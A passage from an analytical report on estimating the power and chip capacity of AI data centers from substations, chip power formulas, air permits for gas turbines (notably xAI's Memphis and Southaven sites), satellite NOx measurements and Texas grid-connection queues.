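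The inference agrees with the utility's account. In MLGW (2025), an update from May 5, 2025, Memphis Light, Gas and Water reported that xAI was receiving 150 MW, 8 MW from the existing substation and 142 MW from the new one. xAI had asked for another 150 MW, and another substation was being built to supply it. This agreement is a weak test of the inference, because the utility had published its figures five months before the date of the image. The Federation also notes that the northwestern substation was supplying 142 MW instead of 150 MW, and concludes that exact estimates may not be possible from images.

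The comparison worked partly because the same utility had built both substations for the same customer within about a year. The area of a substation yard is generally a poor guide to its capacity. Higher voltages need wider gaps between equipment, and a utility may leave room for transformers it will add later. It can also raise the capacity of an existing yard. Before Colossus opened, the local television station WREG reported that the utility would spend $760,000 to increase a nearby substation to 50 MW. An upgrade like that might change little that an analyst could see from above.

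The larger weakness of this route is that it can miss onsite power. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had chips needing 278 MW of IT power by February 17, 2025, but the northwestern substation was not yet fully connected on March 6. Gas turbines were supplying most of the power, so an analyst who looked only at the grid connection would have estimated a small fraction of the site's real size.

The same comparison is much closer for 2026. Cleanview concludes from satellite images that the southeastern substation is complete and that the site has 300 MW of grid power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that would support only 214 MW of IT power, less than the 340 MW that Epoch AI gave on June 16, 2026. Cleanview also counts 12 remaining turbines of about 16.5 MW each, which add about 198 MW for a total of about 498 MW. That is slightly more than the 476 MW that 340 MW of IT power would need at that PUE.

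A substation can also look finished long before it carries power. Epoch AI noted that the southeastern substation appeared complete on September 17, 2025, but did not seem to be connected to the building. Construction was still visible in October, and an image from February 2026 shows red cables leading to the data center, which in this case were better evidence of use than the substation.

### From megawatts to chips

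Epoch AI calculates a site's power from a disclosed chip count with this formula:

*IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead*

Server power per chip includes a share of the processors, memory and internal networking in the same server. IT overhead adds 14% for switches and other equipment. Epoch AI applies this figure to every type of chip, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for a cluster of GB200 servers. For the first 100,000 H100 chips at Colossus 1, this method gives 139 MW of IT power, or 1.39 kW per chip, although Nvidia rates the chip alone at 0.7 kW.

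At most sites the chip count is unknown, so Epoch AI runs the calculation in reverse:

*Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)*

Server overhead is the power of the whole server divided by the power of its AI chips. Epoch AI calculates it as 1.53 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Nvidia rates each of the 72 B200 chips in that system at 1.2 kW, so each chip needs 1.2 × 1.53 × 1.14, or about 2.09 kW of IT power. Epoch AI applies the same combined factor (1.53 × 1.14, or 1.74) to chips from other manufacturers, whose servers are less well documented.

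The last step converts the chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares 8-bit speeds because it believes most large training runs use that format. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's speed as 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, but this assumes sparsity, a technique that skips calculations involving zeros. Most training runs don't use it, so Epoch AI halves the figure to 1.979 × 10¹⁵ and treats the newer chips the same way. On this measure, a B200 equals about 2.5 H100s.

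For a site with 100 MW of IT power, the choice of chip gives these results:

| Assumed chip | IT power per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.39 kW | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| B200 | 2.09 kW | 48,000 | 121,000 |

An analyst who assumes B200s at a site full of H100s will overstate its computing capacity by about two thirds, and the opposite mistake understates it by 40%. Mistaking total facility power for IT power causes an error almost as large. If the 100 MW were total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4, the site would have only 71 MW of IT power, enough for 34,000 B200s.

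The chip counts in the table are about a tenth lower than those for the 100 MW site in the first section, even though the chips are the same. The first section used Ontiveros and colleagues' figure of 120 kW for an NVL72 rack, while Epoch AI's factors imply about 132 kW. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, in his notes on Fairwater, rates the rack at 140 kW, which would reduce the number of B200s to about 45,000. An analyst who knows which chip a site uses can therefore still be off by 10 to 15%.

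Product names also cause mistakes. A GB200 is a module that contains two B200 chips, and an NVL72 rack holds 36 GB200s, or 72 B200s. According to Epoch AI, an industry source who mentions "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 B200s. Reading the phrase as 50,000 modules would double the estimated size of the site.

When nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from the data center's owner and opening date. It estimates how many chips of each type the large companies have acquired in each quarter, and it assumes a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. For a Google site that opened in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

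Omaha shows how much depends on this inference. Epoch AI gives each of the five buildings the same 79 MW of IT power, but their computing capacity differs by a factor of ten:

| Omaha building | Opening date | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,400 |
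| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,100 |

These are Epoch AI's figures as of September 3, 2026. The last two rows are the least certain because they depend on chips that Google has not yet installed, in buildings whose construction had not begun in May 2026. Epoch AI projects that the site's IT power will grow by two thirds between 2026 and 2028, from 237 MW to 395 MW, while its computing capacity will more than quadruple. Most of the projected growth in computing capacity therefore comes from assumptions about future chips.

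The one-quarter lag is not always right either. Microsoft named GB200 servers as the equipment for Fairwater Wisconsin in September 2025, but the first building did not open until April 16, 2026. A one-quarter lag would point to chips sold around the start of 2026, when Nvidia's newer GB300 was already on the market. Epoch AI lists B200s for the site, consistent with Microsoft's statement. Without that statement, an analyst could easily have chosen the wrong generation.

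Some owners also mix chip generations in one building. By July 2025, Colossus 1 held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s, according to figures Elon Musk posted. The H200 has the same 8-bit speed as the H100. The B200s made up 13% of the chips but more than a quarter of the site's capacity in H100-equivalents.

The ownership estimates can also be circular. Epoch AI's count of xAI's chips comes from its own analysis of xAI's data centers, and its count of Amazon's chips comes partly from Amazon's sites. If it used those counts to work out which chips the same sites contain, the two estimates would appear to confirm each other without any new evidence. Epoch AI avoids this by using only ownership data it obtained independently, which leaves it with less data for these two companies.

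## What do air permits for generators and gas turbines reveal?

Backup generators and gas turbines like those at Colossus 1 burn fuel and emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. In the United States, a company therefore generally needs an air permit before installing them. The permit application describes the equipment in detail, and the public can usually read it.

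### Who issues permits and what the files contain

The Clean Air Act requires each state to have a plan for meeting national air quality limits. The plan must include a program called New Source Review, which requires developers to get approval before building anything that pollutes. State and local agencies issue the vast majority of these approvals, according to *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency.

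How strict the review is depends on how much a site could emit, which may be far more than it does emit. A site is a major source if it could emit more than a threshold amount of some pollutant, generally 100 or 250 US tons (91 or 227 tonnes) a year where the air meets national limits. A major source faces a detailed review and has to use the best available pollution controls. A site below the threshold is a minor source. A site that would exceed the threshold can become a "synthetic minor" source if its owner accepts an enforceable limit, for instance on how many hours the generators run.

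Data centers often use minor permits for backup generators because approval is faster, according to S&P Global. A minor permit therefore does not mean that a site is small. Some permit files also contain little detail, because states can write one set of conditions for a whole category of equipment and a developer then only has to show that it qualifies. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* reports that developers in Texas are building AI power plants under such a permit.

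A full application is much more useful:

| Item in the file | What an analyst can work out | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number and model of generators and turbines | Nameplate capacity, the maximum output stated by the manufacturer | Spare units; equipment for later phases |
| Emission limit for each unit | Size of the unit and its pollution controls | Actual emissions may differ |
| Yearly emission totals | How many hours the applicant assumes the units will run | The total is a ceiling, which plants rarely reach |
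| Site plan | Number and position of buildings | Plans change |
| Applicant and address | A link to land records and building filings | The applicant may be a power developer or a shell company |

### From a list of generators to megawatts

The simplest way to estimate total generator capacity is to multiply the number of generators by their rating. *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* does this with the permit file for one Google campus, which lists 173 diesel backup generators with a combined 519 MW, or 3 MW each.

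At an ordinary cloud data center, the backup generators have to power the whole site when the grid fails, so their combined capacity is an upper limit on facility power. This limit is usually too high because operators install spares. A building that draws 60 MW could run on 20 generators of 3 MW each. With one spare for every five, it would have 24, and an analyst adding up their capacity would estimate 72 MW.

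At the Google campus, the same calculation probably gives too low a figure, because the file also lists 20 gas turbines and only Buildings 1 to 4 run on the ordinary grid. Thirteen of the turbines are a ProEnergy model that produces about 50 MW, and the other seven derive from the same General Electric design. If all 20 are about that size, they total roughly 1 GW, almost twice the capacity of the diesels. Ten more diesels exist only to start the campus when it has no other power, so an analyst should leave them out of the calculation.

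Backup at the largest AI sites is now often far below peak load. A training run can resume from a saved copy, so a power cut delays the owner's work but does not cut off customers as a failure at a bank's data center would. A site with its own turbines can keep a few in reserve, and batteries can cover short gaps. Colossus 1 has more than 240 Tesla Megapacks, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, a profile of xAI's sites in the newsletter Measured AI. At about 2 MW and 3.9 megawatt-hours each, they could carry the whole site for about two hours if it draws 476 MW in total. Batteries emit nothing, so air permits do not cover them.

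xAI also accepts interruptions to its grid supply. It agreed to cut its demand by 50 to 80% when the grid is under stress, four or five times a year for two to four hours. A company that can do this has less need for diesels, and an analyst who expects full backup will underestimate its site.

### The Memphis turbines

The Federation of American Scientists dates the permit for 15 turbines at Colossus 1 to 2024, which makes the 35 in the aerial photographs from spring 2025 look like a breach of it. Other records put the permit later. Epoch AI lists a turbine permit from July 2025 among its sources for the site, and Measured AI describes the fleet in the photograph as largely unpermitted. The most likely sequence is this:

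| Date | Turbines at Colossus 1 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2024 | Up to 18 | Measured AI |
| March 31, 2025 | About 35, with 421 MW | Aerial photographs for the Southern Environmental Law Center |
| From about May 2025 | xAI removes temporary units as grid power arrives | Measured AI |
| July 2025 | Permit for 15, with about 247 MW | The permit |
| October 19, 2025 | 12 visible | Satellite image |

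The comparison of 35 turbines with 15 uses a count from March and a permit from July. More accurately, xAI ran a large fleet for months without the permit and then obtained one for a smaller, permanent fleet.

The photographs were a better guide to the site's power than any permit at the time. The site had 278 MW of IT power in February 2025, or about 389 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.4, and the 35 turbines could supply slightly more than that. A turbine count alone can mislead, because turbines vary in size. The 35 averaged 12 MW, while the 15 in the permit are rated at 16.5 MW each, so the number of turbines fell by 57% between the photograph and the permit but their capacity fell by only 41%.

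The Federation also uses the square gray air filters beside the exhaust stacks to help identify turbines in satellite images. The 12 turbines visible in October 2025 were within the permit's limit of 15, but the image cannot show whether they met its limit of 87.14 tons of NOx a year.

Companies can defend unpermitted turbines as temporary. Federal law treats portable "nonroad engines" as mobile sources, like vehicles, which need no permit before construction. Clark Hill, a law firm, notes that the EPA has suggested turbines could qualify, although the current definition of a nonroad engine does not mention them. In Memphis, the Southern Environmental Law Center demanded penalties of $25,000 a day and an order to stop the turbines. xAI removed the temporary units, and the Center then appealed against the July permit, using more satellite images as evidence. The dispute over temporary units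 continued in Mississippi, where xAI had already begun to build a larger plant.

### The Southaven power plant

Colossus 2 gets almost none of its electricity from the grid. The Memphis utility supplies about 0.5 MW, and the rest comes from a gas plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, which xAI built on the site of a former Duke Energy power station. The plant also supplies a third data center, Colossus 3.

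On March 11, 2026, Mississippi's environment department gave MZX Tech, an xAI subsidiary, a major-source permit for 41 permanent turbines. The permit is a good example of a file that analysts can check for internal consistency. The turbine models and ratings below come from Measured AI, and the NOx limits come from *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026).

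| Turbine model | Number | Rating | Combined capacity | NOx limit per turbine | Combined NOx limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar PGM-130 | 17 | 16.5 MW | 281 MW | 0.66 kg/h | 11.2 kg/h |
| Solar Titan 350 | 16 | 35 MW | 560 MW | 1.38 kg/h | 22.1 kg/h |
| ProEnergy 6000PE | 8 | 50 MW | 400 MW | 1.70 kg/h | 13.6 kg/h |
| Total | 41 | | 1,241 MW | | 46.9 kg/h |

The capacity agrees with the "approximately 1.2 GW" that Measured AI gives for the plant. Emission limits can also reveal the size of a fleet. The smallest turbines at Southaven are each allowed to emit 5.6 tons a year. The Memphis limit of 87.14 tons is equivalent to 5.8 tons for each of 15 turbines with the same rating and the same kind of controls. An analyst could therefore have used the Southaven figure and the Memphis limit to estimate the number of turbines at Memphis to within one.

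But while xAI built the permanent plant, it ran portable turbines on trailers instead of the turbines in the permit. In a letter of July 29, 2025, the state had classed the portable turbines as mobile sources that needed no permit, as long as each stayed on its trailer and left within twelve months. xAI began bringing them in during August 2025. The fleet grew from 18 to 57 by May 15, 2026, and to 69 by August 2026.

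Operators file no permit applications for exempt turbines, so at first analysts had no official list of the portable fleet. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act, arguing that the turbines needed permits, and the case made public an inventory by xAI's consultants. Kim Laufenberg, an expert for the NAACP, compared this inventory with aerial images and sorted the 57 turbines by model. The defense disagreed about four of them, so even good images may not be enough to identify a turbine's model.

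On June 15, 2026, the federal government asked the court to let it join the case and to dismiss the suit permanently, arguing that the suit threatened national, economic and energy security. The state also reached an agreed order with MZX Tech in 2026. Gauld and colleagues take each turbine's type, capacity, pollution controls, arrival date and retirement date from the order's appendix. By August 2026 the 69 turbines had a combined nameplate capacity of 1,771 MW. Only 14 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), equipment that removes most NOx from the exhaust. The earliest retirement date is August 18, 2026, about a year after the first trailers arrived, when the exemption would have run out.

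An analyst with only the March permit would have had the wrong number of turbines, the wrong models and a capacity 30% too low.

### Measuring the turbines from orbit

Gauld and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the nonprofit Carbon Mapper, estimated what the Southaven fleet emits without relying on xAI's records. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that stays above North America and maps nitrogen dioxide (NO₂), one of the two gases that make up NOx, every hour. Each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 km, so TEMPO cannot see a turbine, and the plume from one plant can disappear in the noise of a single image. The method has five steps:

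1. Take the cloud-free images from a two-week period, keep those with a wind of at least 3 metres per second, rotate them so that the wind always blows in the same direction, and average them. The plume then adds up while the noise cancels out.
2. Subtract the average pattern from December 2024 to June 2025, before the turbines arrived, to remove pollution from Memphis itself.
3. Add up the NO₂ across the plume at several distances downwind and multiply by the wind speed. This gives the amount that passes each hour.
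4. Multiply by 1.38 to convert NO₂ into total NOx.
5. Correct the result by comparing the method with measurements at known power plants.

In the last step, the researchers compared satellite estimates with readings from continuous smokestack monitors at seven American power plants. The estimates followed the readings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77, but were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average. Other researchers have also found that TEMPO underestimates emissions at large power plants. Correcting for this bias raised the Southaven average from 489 to 870 kg of NOx an hour, with an uncertainty of 165 kg, for the period from the end of February to mid-August 2026. The estimate peaked in August at about 1,250 kg an hour.

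The measured average is about 19 times the 47 kg an hour that the permit would allow for the permanent plant, with a 95% confidence range of 11 to 26. Without the correction, it would still be ten times as high. Other causes are unlikely because the wind weakened by only 15% after the turbines started, while average NO₂ within 10 km rose by 50%, and a neighbouring Tennessee Valley Authority plant emitted only about 20 kg an hour. However, the ratio compares two different fleets, the temporary turbines and the permanent plant that regulators reviewed. The court case concerns whether the temporary turbines needed a permit at all.

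The exact size of the emissions is less certain. Laufenberg calculated that the 57 turbines present in May could emit at most about 5,300 tons a year, or 549 kg an hour, and that the smaller fleets of March and April could emit much less. The satellite average is higher than all of these limits, so either the turbines emit more than Laufenberg assumed or the satellite estimate is too high. The estimate may be too high because its correction came from isolated power plants, whereas Southaven is next to a city and needed a different method for removing the background. Without the correction, the average would be 489 kg an hour, which is below the May limit.

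The method also works only for plants that emit a lot of NOx. Gauld and colleagues first detected a plume in December 2025, at 530 kg an hour, although portable turbines had been arriving since August. They say that emissions at the permitted 47 kg an hour would be undetectable. At the emission rates in the March permit, a plant would need about 14 GW of turbines to produce as much NOx as that first plume. Once xAI replaces the portable turbines with the permitted ones, TEMPO should no longer be able to detect the plant, even at full power.

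Where the method works, it shows whether the turbines are running, which a photograph cannot. At Southaven, emissions rose later than installed capacity, which suggests that xAI was using only part of the fleet at first. Estimating electricity output from NOx emissions is much harder. Gauld and colleagues estimate that turbines without SCR emit 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour, assuming that all of them ran at full output. The permitted turbines would emit about 0.04 grams per kilowatt-hour. Average emissions of 870 kg an hour could therefore come from less than 1 GW of turbines without SCR or about 23 GW of the permitted ones.

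Electricity is in turn a rough guide to computing, because chips differ in efficiency and the plant serves two data centers. The study also attributes about 770,000 chips to Colossus 2 alone, but its source, Measured AI, gives that number for all three Colossus data centers together.

### Amazon's plant in West Texas

Air permits can also help identify a site's owner if another record supplies the name. In January 2026, the developer Pacifico Energy announced that it had permits for GW Ranch, a 7.65 GW gas plant in Pecos County, Texas. The *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, from the state's environment agency (TCEQ), names the applicant as Pacifico GW LLC. It places the site on Highway 18, about 17 miles north of Fort Stockton, and describes a plant that would power on-site data centers without a grid connection, but it does not mention a customer.

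The customer's name came from building records. Texas requires developers to register large building projects so that the state can check access for disabled people. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists Building A of "Pecos County Data Center", at 6000 TX-18, registered on August 4, 2026. The owner is Amazon Data Services, Inc., the estimated cost is $300 million, and the floor area is 189,060 square feet (about 17,600 square metres).

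Both records refer to Highway 18 in the same county, but that isn't enough to show that they describe the same site. Alliance News' *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centres* (2026) reports that Cleanview used satellite images to connect three Amazon construction filings to the gas plant. Amazon confirmed the project within days. Cleanview says it made the link in a few hours, after spending two and a half years building its database. The images were used only to match the two addresses, and all the other information came from documents.

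The plant's capacity is a very loose guide to the size of the data center:

| Figure | Source | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 7.65 GW | Air permit | Nameplate capacity of 35 gas turbines |
| Over 5 GW | Pacifico Energy | Power that customers could eventually receive |
| 4 GW | Cleanview | A planned expansion of Amazon's campus |
| 75 MW | Cleanview | One of the first buildings, expected in 2027 |

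Each turbine produces about 219 MW, so 23 of them could supply 5 GW and the other 12 would be in reserve. A plant with no grid connection needs a large reserve to cover turbines under repair and lower output in hot weather. Pacifico promises that power will be available more than 99.99% of the time.

The emission totals don't account for this reserve. The application lists 33.2 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, or about 450 grams per kilowatt-hour if all 35 turbines run at full power all year. An efficient turbine of this type emits roughly that much, so the applicant evidently assumed the whole plant would run continuously. Webb (2026), in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*, compares the total with the country's dirtiest power plant in 2024, an Alabama coal plant that emitted just over 20 million tons. That compares a legal limit with actual emissions, and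 GW Ranch will probably emit much less than its permit allows.

### Rule changes in 2026

Analysts may soon find less in air permit files. Under a federal rule from 1973, an agency considering a permit must publish a notice in the affected area, make the application available and accept comments for 30 days. The notice typically gives the facility's name and address. On July 1, 2026, the EPA proposed to drop this requirement for minor sources and let each state decide whether to keep it. By October 6 the agency had received more than 4,200 comments but had not adopted the change (Jones, 2026, *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback*).

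The EPA argues that its proposed change to public notice rules would speed up permits without altering emission standards. Environmental Protection Network's *EPA Proposal Threatens Public Notice for Some Data Center Air Permits* objects that gas plants for AI data centers could qualify as synthetic minor sources and escape public notice. If a state dropped the requirement, an analyst could probably still request the file for a known site but would no longer learn of new sites from the notices.

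Another proposal, from May 2026, would let developers put up building shells and some foundations before they receive a permit, according to The National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026). Satellite images might then show a site before an agency had approved its generators. If the EPA also decides that portable turbines are mobile sources, fleets like the one at Southaven could operate without a permit file.

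On July 27, 2026, the EPA issued guidance that the federal Acid Rain Program does not cover power plants with no connection to the public grid (Jones, 2026, *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift*). Large power plants in the program have to monitor their smokestacks continuously, and the EPA publishes their hourly emissions and electricity output. Gauld and colleagues used such data to calibrate their satellite estimates. The same data for an off-grid plant would show almost directly how much power its data centers were using. Plants like Southaven and GW Ranch may now never have to report these data unless their owners connect them to the grid, as Amazon says it plans to do with its Texas campus.

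## What do grid connection requests and utility filings say about planned sites?

Most developers want a grid connection, even if they start on their own turbines, and they have to request it years before a site opens. The request can be the earliest official trace of a planned data center, but it is weak evidence that anyone will build it. By late July 2026, companies had requested 474 GW of connections to the Texas grid, about 90% of it for data centers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). That grid's record demand is a little over 90 GW.

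### From a form to a live connection

A large-load request is an application to connect a very large electricity user, and pending requests form a queue. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, keeps a queue for users of 75 MW or more. A project passes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | The developer gives its utility a form with the size, place and date it wants | Only a larger statewide total |
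| Study | The utility models whether its lines can carry the load, and ERCOT reviews the result | Total megawatts under review |
| Deposit and agreement | The developer proves it controls the land, puts up money for grid upgrades and signs a contract | Totals, plus whatever the company or utility tells investors |
| Approval to energize | ERCOT checks how the site would behave during grid disturbances and allows it to switch on | Total megawatts approved; by now the substation is visible from above |
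| Operation | The site draws power, often rising to its full load over several years | Total of observed peaks |

Connection studies used to hold up projects because utilities examined them one at a time. By the time a study was finished, other developers had joined the queue and the result was out of date. Jeff Billo, an ERCOT vice president, called this a "study doom loop", according to KEDT's *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers, other large loads* (2026). In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a replacement called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies all qualifying projects together and allocates grid capacity to them for each year from 2028 to 2032. Projects far enough along count as "base load" and keep the capacity they already have. Those classed as "studied load" share whatever capacity the study finds, and ERCOT leaves other projects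 for later batches.

Generators go through similar steps, but their requests are public. ERCOT had 2,008 active requests from power plants and batteries on February 28, 2026, totaling 453,562 MW, and it publishes each project's name, county, size and fuel. Interconnection.fyi's newsletter *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* (2026) could therefore report that 37 generators joined the queues it follows in two weeks, and that nearly all the new capacity in Texas was gas. Nobody can do the same for data centers, because utilities treat them as customers, whose details are confidential, and an ERCOT rule allows the operator to publish the large-load queue only as total megawatts. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an independent website, had to rebuild the queue's history from 30 ERCOT slide decks.

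### The mid-Atlantic and the Midwest

PJM, the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, has no public queue of data centers. A developer applies to the local utility, and PJM learns of the project when the utility reports it for the yearly load forecast. PJM publishes the expected added load by utility area, without naming sites. Utilities reveal more when they present plans for a new line or substation to PJM's transmission planners. Their slides often give a county, a substation name, an expected load and a date, but refer to the data center's owner only as a customer.

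Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia, also tells investors how many megawatts are at each of three contract stages: engineering a substation, building it and supplying electricity. An analyst can't assign these totals to individual sites, but they separate the capacity developers have committed money to from the capacity they have only inquired about.

MISO works much like PJM. Its most useful record is the list of transmission projects that utilities want to start before the next annual plan, often because a large customer is in a hurry.

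### Why the queue is so much larger than the construction

The Texas queue of large-load connection requests grew from 38 GW in September 2022 to 63 GW at the end of 2024. It reached 226 GW by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, and 410 GW by late March 2026. Construction grew much more slowly. Much of the last jump came when ERCOT added 137 new requests, totalling about 140 GW, in a single month. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) traces it to one utility, Oncor, which serves the Dallas area.

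Developers file in several places because they don't know where they will get power first. A company planning one 1 GW campus can add 5 GW to the queue by requesting power at five sites. Speculators also file without financing or construction plans, hoping to profit from a place in the queue. Until recently, joining the queue required only an information form, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026).

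Texas tried to discourage this with a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, which requires applicants to pay a $100,000 fee, prove that they control the site and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests* predicted that the fee would shrink the queue, but the queue has doubled. The fee is small for a large project. A 1,000 MW campus would pay $100 per megawatt, while its financial security for Batch Zero, which the energy data firm Enverus puts at $50,000 per megawatt, would be $50 million. The disclosure rule also covers only Texas, so a developer choosing between Texas and Ohio doesn't have to mention the Ohio request.

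In Ohio, requests for power fell by more than half after data centers had to make a larger financial commitment. The utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers around Columbus in 2023, when developers were asking for about 30 GW. In July 2025 state regulators approved new terms under which a large data center must pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity it reserves, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. When the utility reopened its queue on those terms, developers asked for about 13 GW. The comparison isn't perfect, because the 30 GW were inquiries and the 13 GW were formal applications.

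### How much of the requested load exists

Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives ERCOT's breakdown for April 2026, when the total was 445.8 GW:

| Status | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

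The queue total includes sites that are already running. The 5.9 GW also covers crypto mines and other large users, so AI data centers account for only part of it.

lli-radar gives a lower figure for operating load, 3.9 GW in March 2026, although both sources agree that ERCOT had approved about 9 GW. The likely reason is the way ERCOT adds up peaks. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) defines observed load as the sum of each project's own highest consumption, even if the projects peaked on different days. The lower number is probably the most that they ever drew at the same moment.

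Neither 1.3% nor lli-radar's 0.9% is a conversion rate, because most of these requests are less than two years old and many ask for power around 2030. Following an older group of requests is a fairer test. If every megawatt operating in April 2026 had already been in the queue in September 2022, about 15% of the 38 GW requested then would have come online within three and a half years. The true share is lower because some of the load operating in 2026 must have joined the queue later, though some of the 2022 projects may still open.

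By July 28, 2026, more projects had completed the required work. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation to state legislators, lists 326 projects with about 205 GW that were eligible for Batch Zero. Another 315 projects with 274 GW had no qualifying study, and 47 with 20 GW had not supplied a computer model of how their equipment reacts to disturbances. These categories add up to about 498 GW, 24 GW more than the total in the news reports, so the size of the queue depends on which list an analyst uses. The latest total in circulation is still 474 GW, which *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) repeated on November 25.

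ERCOT's preliminary count in September put 362 projects totaling 191.8 GW in Batch Zero (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). That is about twice the grid's record demand. Enverus had screened its own list of 197 projects for readiness and expected only 55 of them, totaling 21.7 GW, to get in. ERCOT's test was evidently much easier to pass than Enverus's, so a place in Batch Zero is only modest evidence that a project will be built.

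Contracted load totals can be inflated too. AEP Texas, a sister company of AEP Ohio, told investors in 2026 that it had 41 GW of contracted new load through 2030 that complied with Senate Bill 6. ERCOT's April breakdown lists only about 31 GW statewide in its last three categories, so AEP Texas must be counting projects that ERCOT had not finished reviewing. AEP warns that the timing depends on available resources.

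### Discounting a 1,000 MW request

An analyst can still use a request by multiplying its megawatts by the chance that the developer will finish the site. In Texas, about 41% of the megawatts on ERCOT's July list were eligible for Batch Zero. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of eligible projects sign an agreement and pay their deposits, and that 80% of those open. The chance that a new request leads to a data center is then 0.41 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 20%.

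Sites also draw less than they reserve. ERCOT had observed 5.9 GW of use against 9.1 GW of approvals, or 65%. Applying that ratio gives these results:

| What the developer has done | Chance of completion | Expected capacity | Expected peak use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed a form | 20% | 197 MW | 128 MW |
| Qualified for Batch Zero | 48% | 480 MW | 312 MW |
| Signed and paid | 80% | 800 MW | 520 MW |
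| Opened the site | 100% | 1,000 MW | 650 MW |

The expected capacity of a fresh request, shown in the first row, falls to about 98 MW if the assumptions are 40% and 60% instead of 60% and 80%. The 65% is probably too low for a finished AI campus, because ERCOT's approvals include sites that have not opened or are still adding servers. For instance, 17 large loads awaiting final approval in August 2026 planned to take about five years to reach their combined 6.6 GW, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

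These averages are useful for a region with many requests. A single site will either open or not, so no developer will build the 197 MW in the first row. Duplicate requests need a separate correction. If a company has filed for the same campus in three places and will build it at most once, the average chance that each request leads to a campus is no more than one in three, before any other discount.

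ERCOT considered something similar for its own forecasts, a "realization rate" based on how many earlier computing projects had connected when expected, but decided to count the loads that qualified for Batch Zero instead. The megawatts in the table are total facility power, so at a peak PUE of 1.4 the 650 MW in the last row would be about 464 MW of IT power.

### Dockets, contracts and transmission plans

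Records about a particular project are more useful than a grid connection queue. Many of them are in a docket, the public file that a state regulator keeps on each case. In most states outside Texas's competitive market, a utility that wants to build a power plant must convince the regulator that its customers need one. It files a load forecast, cost estimates and sworn testimony, and opponents can question its witnesses. Entergy's case for the gas plants that will supply Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is one example.

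Dockets can also include the customer's name. Under Senate Bill 6, a large user that wants to connect directly to a power plant that was already operating in September 2025 needs the commission's approval, and ERCOT first studies the effect on the grid. Amazon has asked to take half the output of a Texas nuclear plant this way, with a decision due by December 12, 2026. Energy News Beat's *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter* reports that ERCOT and the commission's staff recommend approval, with a 30-minute cutoff in emergencies. Analysts should look for the latest version of each document, since some local comments on the deal still cite an early estimate that it would reduce the grid's spare capacity by 2.54%, and the corrected estimate is under one percentage point.

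Utilities sometimes negotiate a special contract with a large customer, and regulators usually have to approve it. The public copy may black out the price, the customer's name and the exact load, but show the contract's length, the minimum payment and the date service starts. The minimum payment is particularly informative because a company that must pay for 85% of its reserved power is unlikely to reserve much more than it needs.

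Rate cases, in which a utility asks to change its prices, contain forecasts of electricity sales that may list large new customers under letters or code names. Errors in the queue can end up in these forecasts. ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April 2026, which its own officials said was wrong, put peak demand in 2032 at 367,790 MW, over four times the record at the time, because it included more than 250,000 MW of large loads.

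Transmission plans link new load to a location. In early 2026, ERCOT's planners were reviewing an Oncor project called the "Southern DFW Load Interconnection". The name gives the region, Dallas–Fort Worth, and the purpose, but not the customer. ERCOT also updates a list of all planned transmission work three times a year. In February 2026, the estimated cost of that work was about $32.6 billion. When a Texas utility applies to build a new high-voltage line, it must file maps of the possible routes, and one end of the line may be a data center's substation.

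### Matching an unnamed load to a site

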